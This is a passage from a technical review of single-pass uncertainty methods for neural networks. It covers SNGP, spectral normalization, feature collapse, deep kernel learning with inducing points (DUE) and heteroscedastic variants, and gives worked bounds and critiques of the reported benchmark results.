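| Network | Spectral normalization | GP head | Behaviour away from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network (DNN) | No | No | Uncertain only near the decision boundary |
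| DNN-SN | Yes | No | Better hidden features, but still confident |
| DNN-GP | No | Yes | Still confident in places, especially near the novel cluster |
| SNGP | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |

SNGP's uncertainty map looked much like that of the reference model, an exact GP on the raw coordinates. An ensemble of ten ordinary networks remained confident about the novel cluster. DNN-GP and SNGP have the same head, so the difference between them must come from the body. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to feature collapse.

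Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in a two-moons test in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. A GP head on a plain feed-forward body was confident even far from the data, but it was uncertain there when the body had residual connections and spectral normalization. Because this comparison changes two things at once, it does not isolate the effect of spectral normalization. They also passed a grid of points through a network trained on two round clusters. The unconstrained body squashed the grid onto a single line, and one point far from both clusters landed on top of a class. The constrained body kept the points in roughly the same relative positions.

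The two-moons task is unusually favourable to the method because straight-line distance in the plane is a sensible measure of novelty, and because the body widens each input from 2 numbers to 128, so it doesn't need to discard any information. But an image network must reduce 3,072 pixel values to 640 features. Liu and colleagues also plot the hidden features with t-SNE, which keeps neighbours together but distorts larger distances, so those plots are weak evidence that the body preserves distances.

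### Capping the spectral norm

The spectral norm of a matrix $W$ is its largest singular value:

$$\lVert W \rVert_2 = \max_{v \neq 0} \frac{\lVert Wv \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Computing it exactly after every training step would be slow. Power iteration estimates it with two matrix–vector products. Starting from a vector $u$ of length 1, one step is

$$v = \frac{W^\top u}{\lVert W^\top u \rVert}, \qquad \hat\lambda = \lVert Wv \rVert, \qquad u \leftarrow \frac{Wv}{\hat\lambda}$$

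Each step turns $v$ further towards the direction that $W$ stretches most. For example, take a matrix that stretches the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. If $u$ starts halfway between the two axes, the first step gives an estimate of 2.86 and the second gives 2.998. The estimate never exceeds the true norm.

Liu and colleagues found that one step per training update was enough. This is plausible because each update changes the weights only slightly, so an implementation that keeps $u$ between updates improves its estimate as training goes on.

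Spectral normalization then rescales the matrix, but only if the estimate exceeds the bound $c$:

$$W \leftarrow \begin{cases} \dfrac{c}{\hat\lambda}\, W & \text{if } \hat\lambda > c \\[4pt] W & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $c = 0.95$, the example matrix shrinks so that it multiplies the first coordinate by 0.95 and the second by 0.32. With $c = 6$, it stays the same.

### How a cap on stretching can limit shrinking

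Formally, the bi-Lipschitz condition on the body is that, for some constants $0 < L_1 < L_2$ and all pairs of inputs,

$$L_1\, d(x, x') \le \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \le L_2\, d(x, x')$$

The upper limit stops small, meaningless changes such as pixel noise from moving the features far. The lower limit rules out feature collapse.

In an ordinary layer, a cap on the spectral norm provides only the upper limit. A matrix of zeros satisfies any cap, yet it maps every input to the same point. Residual networks and transformers are different because their blocks add a correction to the input instead of replacing it:

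$$h_l(x) = x + g_l(x)$$

Suppose that $g_l$ never increases a distance by more than a factor $\alpha < 1$. If $g_l$ is a single weight matrix followed by a ReLU, a spectral norm of at most $\alpha$ guarantees this, because the ReLU itself never increases distances. The triangle inequality then gives both limits. For the lower one, write the difference between two inputs as the difference between the block's outputs minus the difference between the corrections:

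$$\lVert x - x' \rVert \le \lVert h_l(x) - h_l(x') \rVert + \lVert g_l(x) - g_l(x') \rVert \le \lVert h_l(x) - h_l(x') \rVert + \alpha \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Rearranging shows that one block shrinks a distance to no less than $1 - \alpha$ times its original value. For the upper limit, the two differences add up to at most $1 + \alpha$ times the original distance. Over $L$ blocks, the factors multiply:

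$$(1-\alpha)^L\, \lVert x - x' \rVert \le \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \le (1+\alpha)^L\, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Liu and colleagues adapted this proposition from earlier work by Bartlett and others. Their statement also allows $\alpha = 1$, but the lower limit is then 0 and no longer prevents collapse.

The next table gives the limits for twelve blocks, the number in both their main two-moons network and the Wide ResNet 28-10.

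| $\alpha$ | Smallest possible factor | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 130 |
| 0.9 | $10^{-12}$ | 2,200 |
| 1 | 0 | 4,096 |

At 0.9, the guarantee is too weak to be useful. With pixel values between 0 and 1, two CIFAR images can be at most about 55 apart. Even for images that far apart, the proposition guarantees only that their hidden features differ by at least $6 \times 10^{-11}$. At that distance, the RBF kernel is almost exactly 1. At 0.1, the guarantee would be useful, but each block could change its input only slightly.

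A simple network can reach the lower limit. Suppose a training point is at (3, 0), a novel input is at (3, −10), and each block adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(-0.9\,x_2)$ to the second coordinate, $x_2$. The first block moves the novel input to (3, −1) and the second moves it to (3, −0.1), while the training point stays where it is. After twelve blocks, the two are $10^{-11}$ apart, even though every weight matrix has a spectral norm of 0.9.

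Such a network is unlikely to arise by accident. A residual block with zero weights leaves its input unchanged, whereas an ordinary layer with zero weights erases it. To merge two inputs, the residual blocks must learn corrections that cancel the difference between them, and doing so often does not reduce the classification loss. Residual networks may therefore typically preserve distances far better than the worst case suggests, but this is not guaranteed.

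### Where real networks depart from the proposition

For the Wide ResNet, Liu and colleagues set $c$ to 6. When a correction can have a norm of 1 or more, a single block can cancel part of its input completely. In the example above, a weight of −1 instead of −0.9 would move the novel input exactly onto the training point in one step. The proposition therefore gives no lower limit for this network. Each block contains two weight matrices, but even with only one, the upper limit would be $7^{12}$, or about 14 billion.

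For BERT, Liu and colleagues set $c$ to 0.95 and normalize only the pooling layer, which turns the features of a special first token into a summary of the sentence. This layer has no residual connection, so the cap limits how much it stretches distances but not how much it shrinks them. They write that they don't normalize the transformer layers because BERT already preserves distances well after its pretraining, in which it learned to fill in hidden words, and more regularization might harm its predictions. So if SNGP preserves distances in BERT, it does so mostly because of pretraining.

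Liu and colleagues used a one-dimensional convolutional network for the bacterial DNA. The proposition does not apply to this network if it has no residual connections.

The proposition also requires the input and the hidden features to have the same dimension. The Wide ResNet's body maps 3,072 input dimensions to 640 features, and any continuous function that does this must give some different images the same features. The body's last step, for example, averages each of the 640 channels over an 8 × 8 grid, which discards the positions within the grid. Van Amersfoort and colleagues name downsampling as the main limitation of their method, which uses the same kind of body, and leave the study of its practical effect to future work.

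The 2020 experiments add two more steps before the head of the Wide ResNet. A random matrix projects the 640 features down to 128, and layer normalization removes their average and overall scale. The projection changes a typical distance by only about 6%, but 512 of the 640 directions no longer affect the head. Layer normalization can map two feature vectors to the same point if they differ only in length. Liu and colleagues found that performance was not sensitive to either step.

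According to van Amersfoort and colleagues, power iteration can compute the norm exactly for dense layers and 1×1 convolutions, but for larger convolutions they use an approximation that gives a lower bound. If this estimate is too low, the true norm can stay above $c$ even after rescaling.

Batch normalization may matter more. It shifts and scales each channel using the channel's variance and a learned factor $\gamma$, which multiplies distances in that channel by

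$$\frac{|\gamma|}{\sqrt{\text{variance}}}$$

In Wide ResNets trained without spectral normalization, van Amersfoort and colleagues found batch normalization factors of up to about 12, with 95% of channels above 1. SNGP normalizes the convolutions but not these factors. In each Wide ResNet block, batch normalization directly follows the first convolution, so if spectral normalization halves that convolution's weights, the variance falls to a quarter and batch normalization restores the original scale. Van Amersfoort and colleagues therefore cap the batch normalization factors too. This puts a finite upper limit on how much the whole network can stretch distances, but because they use a bound of 3, they have no guaranteed lower limit either.

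Liu and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Smith and others that gives some support to a weaker claim. It concludes that, under mild assumptions, residual networks approximately preserve distances between the low-frequency parts of images, which are roughly what remains after blurring. The result therefore doesn't cover novel inputs that differ from familiar ones only in fine detail.

### Choosing the bound by accuracy

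Liu and colleagues acknowledge most of these gaps, writing that strict preservation is "both impossible and likely undesirable". It is impossible because the network reduces the dimension of its input, and undesirable because a very tight bound pushes each block towards the identity function, which leaves the network unable to learn much. They therefore aim for approximate preservation and tune $c$. They try 0.9, 1, 2 and so on, and keep the smallest value at which the network is as accurate as without the constraint. Dense layers worked with values between 0.95 and 1, while convolutions needed larger ones.

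This is reasonable as engineering, but accuracy on familiar images is weak evidence that the hidden layers keep novel images far from familiar ones. The search finds the tightest constraint that preserves the classifier's accuracy, which may still be too loose to prevent collapse. A bound of 6 also has no effect on any matrix whose norm is already below 6. A more informative test would compare input distances with hidden distances for many pairs of images at several values of $c$.

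The 2020 paper acknowledges that a bound below 1 is sufficient but not necessary for the bi-Lipschitz condition, and that the looser bound for convolutions raises the question of whether another mechanism is at work.

The 2022 paper suggests that a network can push its training loss towards zero by stretching the hidden space along the few directions that separate the classes, which makes its logits very large. The features then respond strongly to changes along those directions and hardly at all to others. Spectral normalization caps this stretching, which would reduce the imbalance even without a lower limit on distances. If this is the main mechanism, spectral normalization works more like ordinary regularization than in the way the proposition describes, and its benefit could depend heavily on the network and training settings. The measured benefit on CIFAR does differ between the two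 papers.

### The two-sided gradient penalty

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), an earlier method from van Amersfoort and others, constrains the body through the training loss instead. At each training input, it penalizes the squared difference between the size of the network's gradient and a fixed target, which discourages the network from being too sensitive or too insensitive to its input. Unlike a cap on the weights, the penalty acts directly against insensitivity, but it is a soft constraint that applies only at the training inputs, and its effect depends on its weight in the loss. Van Amersfoort and colleagues later switched to spectral normalization because it was more stable and faster. In their comparison, DUQ took 3.5 times as long to run as an ordinary Wide ResNet, while SNGP took about as long as the Wide ResNet. Liu and colleagues add that a target of 1 can push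 a residual block's correction towards zero, which leaves only the identity. A very small $c$ has the same drawback, so both methods trade off preserving distances against learning useful features.

### Pixel distance and meaning

Even a body that preserved pixel distances perfectly might not be useful, because pixel distance is a poor measure of content, as the earlier example of the shifted cat photograph showed. Text also has the opposite problem, because a small change such as adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

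Liu and colleagues respond with an argument about distortion. Let $d_S$ be the surface distance between two inputs, such as pixel distance, and $d_X$ the distance in meaning. Their ratio $\rho = d_X/d_S$ is small for the shifted cat and large for the added "not". (The paper's definition has this the wrong way round, which looks like a slip.) If the body preserves surface distances within the limits $L_1$ and $L_2$, substituting $d_S = d_X/\rho$ gives

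$$\frac{L_1}{\rho}\, d_X \le \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \le \frac{L_2}{\rho}\, d_X$$

The body therefore also preserves distances in meaning, but with limits that differ from pair to pair. This matters because the head compares distances across pairs. In the following example, with made-up distances, the body preserves pixel distances exactly:

| Pair of images | Pixel distance | Distance in meaning | $\rho$ | Hidden distance |
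|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph and a shifted copy | 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| A road sign and the same sign with one digit changed | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Both pairs satisfy the inequality, yet the head would treat the shifted copy as much more novel than the altered sign. If the shifted copy means exactly the same as the original, $d_X$ is 0 and no finite upper limit exists. A novelty score needs inputs with more unusual meanings to end up further from the training data. The argument shows only that inputs with different meanings keep different features, and only if $L_1$ is above 0, which the proposition cannot guarantee with $c = 6$.

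Training data can supply the missing information about meaning. Data augmentation teaches a network to ignore changes such as a small rotation, and pretraining on a large corpus teaches it which sentences are similar. Liu and colleagues expect augmentation to preserve meaningful distances better than spectral normalization does, but only near the training data and when people know which changes are harmless. They recommend using both where good augmentations exist. For data such as DNA sequences, where good augmentations are hard to design, they present SNGP on its own as an alternative that adds little computation.

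## Other Gaussian process heads: inducing points and input-dependent label noise

The random-feature head is one of several that researchers have put on a spectrally normalized network. Deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), by van Amersfoort and colleagues, instead summarises the training data with a small set of learned inducing points. Its variance stays high far from the data however large the training set is, but the computation it needs rises steeply with the number of classes. Heteroscedastic SNGP keeps the random features and adds input-dependent noise, so it can represent ambiguous labels as well as unfamiliar inputs. This made it more accurate on shifted images, but on ImageNet it lost most of SNGP's advantage in calibration.

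### Deep kernel learning and inducing points

Deep kernel learning applies a GP's kernel to the features from a network's body and trains the two together. The kernel value between two inputs is $k(h(x), h(x'))$, so the weights of the body become parameters of the kernel, like its length-scale. For regression, the usual objective is the log marginal likelihood, which measures how probable the training targets $y$ were under the GP prior:

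$$\ln p(y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln|K + \tau I| - \tfrac{1}{2}\, y^\top (K + \tau I)^{-1} y + \text{const}$$

The first term is a complexity penalty, because the determinant is large when the prior spreads its probability over many sets of targets. The second term measures the fit to the data.

The objective needs the $N \times N$ kernel matrix, and it assumes Gaussian noise. A sparse variational GP removes both restrictions. It introduces $M$ inducing points $Z$, which are locations in the feature space, and treats the function's values $u$ at those locations as a summary of the whole dataset. The variational distribution $q(u) = N(m, S)$ approximates the posterior over these values. If $k_Z$ lists the kernel values between an input and the inducing points, and $a = K_{ZZ}^{-1}k_Z$, the prediction for that input has mean and variance

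$$a^\top m, \qquad k(x,x) - a^\top (K_{ZZ} - S)\, a$$

Training adjusts $Z$, $m$, $S$, the kernel and the body to maximize a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, known as the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\ln p(y_i \mid f(x_i))\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(u)\,\Vert\,p(u)\right)$$

The sum is again a data-fit term, and the complexity penalty is now the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far $q$ is from the prior. The sum has one term per example, so the model can be trained on minibatches, and the likelihood can be a softmax. The largest matrix to invert is $M \times M$.

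With one inducing point and a prior variance of 1, the predictive variance is $1 - k^2(1 - S)$. Even if unlimited data reduce $S$ to 0, the variance at a distance of 3 from that point is still 0.9999. Variance starvation, in which more data at one location removes the uncertainty elsewhere, therefore cannot occur here.

### Does the objective cause feature collapse?

Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, argued that the marginal likelihood can make a deep kernel overfit. Their starting point is a short calculation. Factor the kernel amplitude out of the covariance by writing $K + \tau I = \sigma^2 A$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma^2$ to zero gives

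$$\hat\sigma^2 = \tfrac{1}{N}\, y^\top A^{-1} y$$

Substituting this makes the data-fit term exactly $-N/2$, regardless of the rest of the kernel. Any difference between two trained kernels must then come from the complexity penalty, $\frac{N}{2}\ln\hat\sigma^2 + \frac{1}{2}\ln|A|$. Ober and colleagues reasoned that $\hat\sigma^2$ can't be reduced much without harming the fit, so training mostly reduces the determinant $|A|$ by making the training points as correlated as possible.

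Van Amersfoort and colleagues extended the argument, concluding that an unconstrained body can increase the marginal likelihood without limit by moving features together. If two inputs have the same features, their rows in the kernel matrix are identical, so its determinant is zero. As the noise also approaches zero, the penalty tends to minus infinity.

The inventors of deep kernel learning published a reply. Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, point out that $\hat\sigma^2$ depends on the features and the targets. Written out in full, the objective is

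$$-\frac{N}{2}\ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\, y^\top A^{-1} y\right) - \frac{1}{2}\ln|A| + \text{const}$$

and its first term still measures the fit to the data. They add that the original argument would apply to any popular kernel. An ordinary RBF kernel could shrink its determinant with a huge length-scale, yet GPs in practice do not learn functions that are almost straight lines.

A calculation with two training points, made for this comparison, shows where each side is right. The noise variance is 1% of the amplitude, and each entry is the change in the objective relative to uncorrelated points.

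| Targets | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | +1.43 | +2.30 |
| 1 and 0.9 | +1.38 | +2.06 |
| 1 and −1 | −1.43 | −2.30 |

The objective rewards merging points with similar targets and penalizes merging points with opposite ones. The informal proof by van Amersfoort and colleagues leaves out the targets, so it fails when the merged points have different ones. But with class labels coded as 1 and −1, a flexible network body can collapse each class to a single point, and the objective then does grow without limit as the noise goes to zero. Unlike a network, which can learn which points to merge, an ordinary RBF kernel with a single length-scale correlates all neighbouring points, including those whose targets differ.

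The objective depends only on training points, so it does not directly push novel inputs onto familiar ones, although the abstract of van Amersfoort and colleagues suggests that it does. The risk is indirect, because a network body that erases the differences within each class leaves few directions in which a novel input could look different.

The argument also extends from exact GPs to inducing points, but not rigorously. Van Amersfoort and colleagues rely on the bound becoming tight with enough inducing points, but their CIFAR-10 model has ten, so the determinant in its KL term involves ten learned locations rather than 50,000 images. The data-fit term may matter more in that model. Variance in the logits lowers the expected log-likelihood, and the body can reduce that variance by moving every training image close to an inducing point.

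SNGP's training loss is a cross-entropy without a determinant, so it lacks the first of these incentives, though its body can still collapse.

### Experiments on overfitting

The experimental results of Ober and colleagues hold whether or not one accepts the theory. On a regression problem with one input and 200 points, the deep kernel produced a jagged curve and wild extrapolations, worse than the same network trained on squared error. The data-fit term settled near −100, as the calculation predicts for 200 points, and the correlations between inputs were close to 1 everywhere.

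Larger datasets gave more mixed results. To predict age from photographs of faces, Ober and colleagues trained an ordinary network, put a sparse GP on top of it and continued training both. Doubling the batch size from 100 to 200 raised the ELBO from 1.03 to 1.43 per example, but the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on test images also rose, from 4.7 to 10.4. On CIFAR-10, increasing the batch size from 100 to 500 raised the test NLL from 1.13 to 1.45. When they froze the pretrained body and trained only the GP, the same increase lowered the NLL from 1.14 to 1.07. They concluded that random variation between small batches protects deep kernels from overfitting, and that a better ELBO does not guarantee better predictions. The deep kernels still had a much lower NLL than the ordinary network, whose NLL on CIFAR-10 was 2.05. These figures are averages over three runs without data augmentation.

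To remedy this, they treat the network's weights as uncertain too. Sampling the weights cut the root-mean-square error on ages from 0.38 to 0.16 (in normalized units), but each prediction then averages over 50 sampled networks, so it no longer takes a single pass. Wilson and colleagues also think a fully Bayesian treatment could help, though it would take a lot of computation. They also suggest, among other things, pretraining, weight decay, and a conditional form of the marginal likelihood. Their reply contains no new experiments on the cases where deep kernels overfitted.

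### Deterministic uncertainty estimation, step by step

DUE's answer is to constrain the body. Earlier deep kernels for images needed a pretraining phase, and one of them squeezed the features down to 25 dimensions, which makes collapse more likely. Van Amersfoort and colleagues place the GP directly on the 640 features of a Wide ResNet and train everything from scratch:

1. Build the body from residual blocks, with spectral normalization on the convolutions and on batch normalization.
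2. Pass 1,000 random training images through the untrained body. Group their features into $M$ clusters with the k-means algorithm, and use the cluster centres as the initial inducing points.
3. Set the initial length-scale to the average distance between those features.
4. For each minibatch, normalize the weights, compute the ELBO, and update the body, the kernel, the inducing points and $q(u)$ together by gradient descent.
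5. For a new image, compute the features once, draw 32 sets of logits from the GP and average their softmax probabilities. The entropy of the average is the uncertainty score.

For regression, the last step is unnecessary because the GP's mean and variance are already the prediction and its uncertainty.

Each class has its own GP with a learned constant mean. Far from the data, the logits therefore return to these constants rather than to zero. The prediction there is uniform only if the constants are equal and the classes have the same prior variance.

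Ten inducing points, one per class, were enough for CIFAR-10, which suggests that the images of a class still form a tight cluster even with the constraint on the network's body. Increasing the number to 1,000 changed the accuracy from 95.6% to 95.5% and the NLL from 0.187 to 0.180, differences that van Amersfoort and colleagues call statistically insignificant. With ten points, an epoch took 107 seconds, compared with 103 for the same network with a softmax head.

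### What DUE achieved

The first experiment was a one-input regression problem with no training data between −3 and 3. With 1,000 training points, both SNGP and DUE gave high uncertainty in this gap. With a million points, SNGP's uncertainty there was about as low as on the training data, while DUE's had hardly changed. SNGP's loss of uncertainty is an example of variance starvation in its output head. This test is harsher than most classification tasks, because confident predictions in classification add little to the precision matrix.

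In 2021, van Amersfoort and colleagues also tested how well each model's uncertainty separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Wide ResNet | 96.2% | 0.932 | 1× |
| DUQ | 94.9% | 0.940 | 3.5× |
| SNGP | 96.0% | 0.940 | 1× |
| Constrained deep kernel with inducing points on a grid | 95.7% | 0.959 | 2× |
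| DUE | 95.6% | 0.958 | 1× |
| Ensemble of five | 96.6% | 0.967 | 5× |

DUE came close to the ensemble but was 0.6 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network. Its ECE was 0.018, the same as Liu and colleagues published for SNGP. The test covers only far out-of-domain images. The comparison with SNGP does not isolate the effect of the head, because DUE also constrains batch normalization.

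Without constraints, the grid-based deep kernel had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than guessing, and DUE's predecessor had 0.876. However, the unconstrained versions used VGG-19, an older network without residual connections, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from spectral normalization.

The last experiment estimated the effect of a treatment on individuals, using about 750 cases from the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP). The model predicts each person's outcome with and without treatment, and the variance of the difference indicates which cases to refer to an expert. The table gives the root-mean-square error on the remaining cases. The shifted version adds a mismatch to the data that makes the task harder.

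| Method | IHDP, 10% referred at random | IHDP, 10% referred by uncertainty | Shifted, 50% at random | Shifted, 50% by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with Monte Carlo dropout | 1.10 | 0.76 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Ensemble of five | 1.14 | 0.76 | 1.74 | 1.19 |
| DUE | 0.91 | 0.48 | 1.63 | 1.05 |

DUE had the lowest error in every column. Part of its advantage comes from better predictions, since it also had the lowest error when referrals were random. The drop in error from random to informed referral shows the effect of the uncertainty estimate itself. On the original data, this drop was 47% for DUE and 33% for the ensemble. On the shifted data, dropout had the largest drop, 45%, compared with 36% for DUE. SNGP was not among the baselines.

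### Random features or inducing points

The two heads differ in more than the shape of their variance.

| | SNGP | DUE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance far from the data | Can fall as the training set grows | Returns to the prior |
| Approximation becomes exact with | Infinitely many random features | As many inducing points as training points (for Gaussian noise) |
| Role of the variance in training | None, computed at the end | Part of the loss |
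| Covariance to store | One $D \times D$ matrix for all classes | One $M \times M$ matrix per class |
| Main settings to choose | Number of features, length-scale, prior precision, amplitude, bound $c$ | Number of inducing points, bound $c$ |

DUE needs less tuning because it learns the kernel's settings along with everything else. However, Ober and colleagues found that a higher ELBO sometimes went with worse predictions, which is a reason for caution about this approach. Inducing points also have a weakness away from the data. In the one-dimensional comparison by Liu and colleagues, the variational GP's mean did not return to zero in gaps in the data.

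The main objection to a variational head is that it is hard to scale. Liu and colleagues chose a Laplace approximation because it gives a closed-form posterior that scales to large tasks, and they applied SNGP to ImageNet. DUE's classification results cover at most ten classes. If each class needs at least one inducing point, $K$ classes require $K$ matrices $S$ of size $K \times K$. That is 1,000 numbers for CIFAR-10 but a billion for ImageNet, which take up 4 GB before counting gradients. Each training step also factorizes a kernel matrix for every class, because each class has its own kernel settings. Sharing one kernel across classes and keeping only the diagonal of each $S$ would remove most of this memory and computation, so the obstacle is DUE's design more than inducing points themselves.

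Lin, Patane and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-Induced Diagonal Gaussian Processes*, use inducing variables in ImageNet experiments, but to compress the uncertainty of the network's weights rather than as an output layer. They also show that a ResNet-18 with a sparse variational GP gives heavily overlapping scores to CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10. They attribute the overlap to the simple Gaussian form of $q(u)$, but the similarity of the two datasets and feature collapse in the network's body could equally well be responsible.

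### Heteroscedastic SNGP

Neither head has a separate term for noisy labels. ImageNet, for example, has about a hundred breeds of dog, and human labellers often confuse them. Fortuin, Collier and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness*, combined SNGP with an earlier method for such noise. Heteroscedastic means that the amount of noise varies with the input. In their model, the logit of class $k$ is

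$$u_k(x) = \phi(x)^\top\beta_k + d_k(x)\,\varepsilon_k + v_k(x)^\top\eta, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim N(0,1), \quad \eta \sim N(0, I_R)$$

The first term is the usual GP head. The second adds independent noise to each class, and the third adds noise that several classes share. If $v_k$ has opposite signs for two breeds, a random draw of $\eta$ shifts the prediction toward one breed and away from the other without making a cat more likely. Small output layers compute $d_k$ and $v_k$ from the hidden features.

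The noise covariance across classes is $VV^\top$ plus a diagonal matrix, where $V$ stacks the vectors $v_k$. A full covariance for ImageNet-21k, which has 21,843 classes, would have 477 million entries per image. The low-rank form needs only $R + 1$ numbers per class, and a variant with fewer parameters shares most of $V$ between images.

For a familiar but ambiguous image, the GP term has low variance and most of the uncertainty comes from the label noise. The GP variance is high for an unfamiliar image, even if the noise is small. The final probabilities combine the two, so we need the separate variances to tell why the model is unsure. The noise layers are ordinary linear layers, so their output is not guaranteed to be meaningful far from the training data.

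The noise term helps training by reducing the loss on mislabelled examples. Suppose a two-class model gives the wrong label a logit of −6. The cross-entropy loss is then 6.0, which pushes the network to bend its decision boundary around that example. If the logit also has a noise variance of 36, the averaged probability of the wrong label is about 0.17 and the loss is 1.8. The loss on correctly labelled examples rises from 0.002 to 0.19, so the noise lowers the average loss if more than about 4% of such labels are wrong. An ordinary network could produce the same probabilities with a smaller logit, so any gain must come from better training rather than from predictions that softmax cannot express.

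The procedure resembles SNGP's, except that each training step draws noise samples, and prediction averages the softmax over draws of both the noise and the weights. As printed, the training algorithm averages the log-probabilities of the samples. By Jensen's inequality, zero-mean noise can then only increase the expected loss, so gradient descent would remove the noise. Averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm avoids this, so the printed version is probably a mistake.

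Fortuin and colleagues report that in other designs the two kinds of uncertainty competed, and the noise layers tended to account for as much of it as possible. Their version avoids this, probably in part because it uses point estimates of the GP weights during training, so only the noise is random then.

### Results with noisy labels and shifted images

On a toy dataset of three concentric circles with different amounts of label noise, accuracy was 80% for an ordinary network, 84% for SNGP, 85% for the noise model alone and 87% for SNGP and the noise model combined. The ImageNet results, averaged over ten runs, show a trade-off. ImageNet-C contains corrupted versions of the test images.

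| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet ECE | ImageNet-C accuracy | ImageNet-C ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 75.9% | 0.033 | 41.9% | 0.096 |
| Noise model alone | 77.1% | 0.033 | 42.4% | 0.111 |
| SNGP | 75.7% | 0.014 | 42.0% | 0.046 |
| Heteroscedastic SNGP | 76.9% | 0.033 | 42.8% | 0.085 |

Adding the noise term to SNGP raises accuracy by about one percentage point, but it more than doubles the calibration error on the original images and almost doubles it on the corrupted ones.

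ImageNet-21k provides stronger evidence for the method. Fortuin and colleagues trained on its 21,843 classes and tested on ordinary ImageNet and four shifted versions of it. Heteroscedastic SNGP had the highest accuracy on all five. It reached 80.6% on ordinary ImageNet, compared with 79.9% for SNGP and 79.6% for the noise model alone, and 61.3% on ImageNet-C, compared with 60.2% and 59.0%. The gains are small, but they appear where one would expect both terms to help, since the labels are noisy and the test images differ from the training images.

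The CIFAR-100 experiment provides little evidence about detecting novel inputs. With CIFAR-10 as near out-of-domain data, every method had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.51, which is about chance level. With photographs of places as far out-of-domain data, the best value was 0.525. Fortuin and colleagues describe their method as on par with the best, but none of the methods worked on this task. The ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.44 on the far data, which is worse than guessing and may indicate a problem with the score or the set-up.

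### A flexible version for particle accelerators

*Flexible Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Process for Dynamic Aperture Prediction* (El-Bachir, Van der Veken and colleagues, September 2026) adapts the method to predict the dynamic aperture of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The dynamic aperture is the region of starting conditions from which particles keep circulating for a set number of turns. Physicists map it by simulating the paths of many particles, which takes a lot of computing time. With a classifier that predicts whether a particle is stable and estimates how uncertain each prediction is, they could focus the simulations on the uncertain cases.

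The flexible version keeps the logit equation but learns the variances in it. Each class has its own prior variance for the GP weights $\beta_k$ and for the noise variable $\varepsilon_k$, and each component of $\eta$ has one too. These variances also absorb the softmax temperature. El-Bachir and colleagues learn them by empirical Bayes, which means choosing the values that make the training labels most probable, instead of tuning them on held-out data:

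1. Draw 2,048 sets of weights and noise variables from the prior, and average the probability that they give to the labels. Adjust the body, the noise layers and the variances to increase this average.
2. Fix all of these and find the most probable weights and noise variables with Newton's method.
3. Fit a Laplace posterior around them, and average the softmax over draws from it.

Only the network's architecture and the spectral norm bound still need manual tuning. The first step maximizes a marginal likelihood over an entire network, so Ober and colleagues' warning applies to it. The estimate is also crude because, with 512 examples in a batch, the draw that happens to fit best will usually dominate the average.

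A more basic difficulty is that in the flexible version, as the equations stand, all inputs share the same $\varepsilon_k$ and $\eta$, whereas in the model of Fortuin and colleagues every input has its own noise. The second step fits these shared noise terms to the data like weights. With two classes and $R = 2$, they are four numbers estimated from over a million examples, so their posterior should be very narrow. They can then hardly represent ambiguity that more data would not remove.

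The training set had 1,065,273 simulated particles and the test set had 131,593. One comparison method, deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), fits a Gaussian to the hidden features of each class and treats low density as a sign of uncertainty.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96.1% | 0.020 | 114 |
| DDU | 97.0% | 0.016 | 114 |
| Flexible heteroscedastic SNGP | 96.8% | 0.019 | 39 |

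DDU was slightly more accurate and slightly better calibrated, but each method had only one training run, so differences this small may be due to chance. The flexible model reached its best result in about a third of the epochs. El-Bachir and colleagues lacked the resources for an ensemble.

They prefer their own model because of its uncertainty maps for three accelerator configurations. Its uncertainty was high along the edge of the stable region, whereas DDU's was sometimes high in the interior. But the two models' maps show different quantities. The variance of a predicted probability naturally peaks where the classes meet, while a density score measures unfamiliarity, which need not peak there.

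The accelerator experiment does not include plain SNGP or the original heteroscedastic SNGP as baselines, so the only direct evidence for the new features comes from a toy problem with two noisy circles. At four increasing levels of label noise, the flexible version's accuracy was 92.0%, 91.2%, 86.4% and 62.8%, compared with 90.0%, 90.0%, 80.0% and 63.6% for the original. With 500 test points, only the gap at the third level is clearly larger than sampling error.

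## Results reported by the method's authors on shifted and out-of-domain data

Liu and colleagues tested SNGP on photographs and chatbot requests in 2020, and added larger images and bacterial DNA in 2022. A single SNGP was much better calibrated than an ordinary network on corrupted images, and better at detecting most kinds of out-of-domain input. Ensembles of ordinary networks were more accurate on every task. The results in the two papers conflict on whether spectral normalization helps at all on images. These first results are not the current state of the art, and other groups have since run their own tests.

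### Tasks, networks and comparison methods

| Training data | Network | Corrupted test data | Out-of-domain test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet 28-10 | CIFAR-10-C | SVHN (far), CIFAR-100 (near) |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet 28-10 | CIFAR-100-C | SVHN (far), CIFAR-10 (near) |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C | – |
| CLINC | BERT | – | Requests outside the 150 services |
| Bacterial DNA | One-dimensional convolutional network | – | 60 classes of bacteria discovered later |

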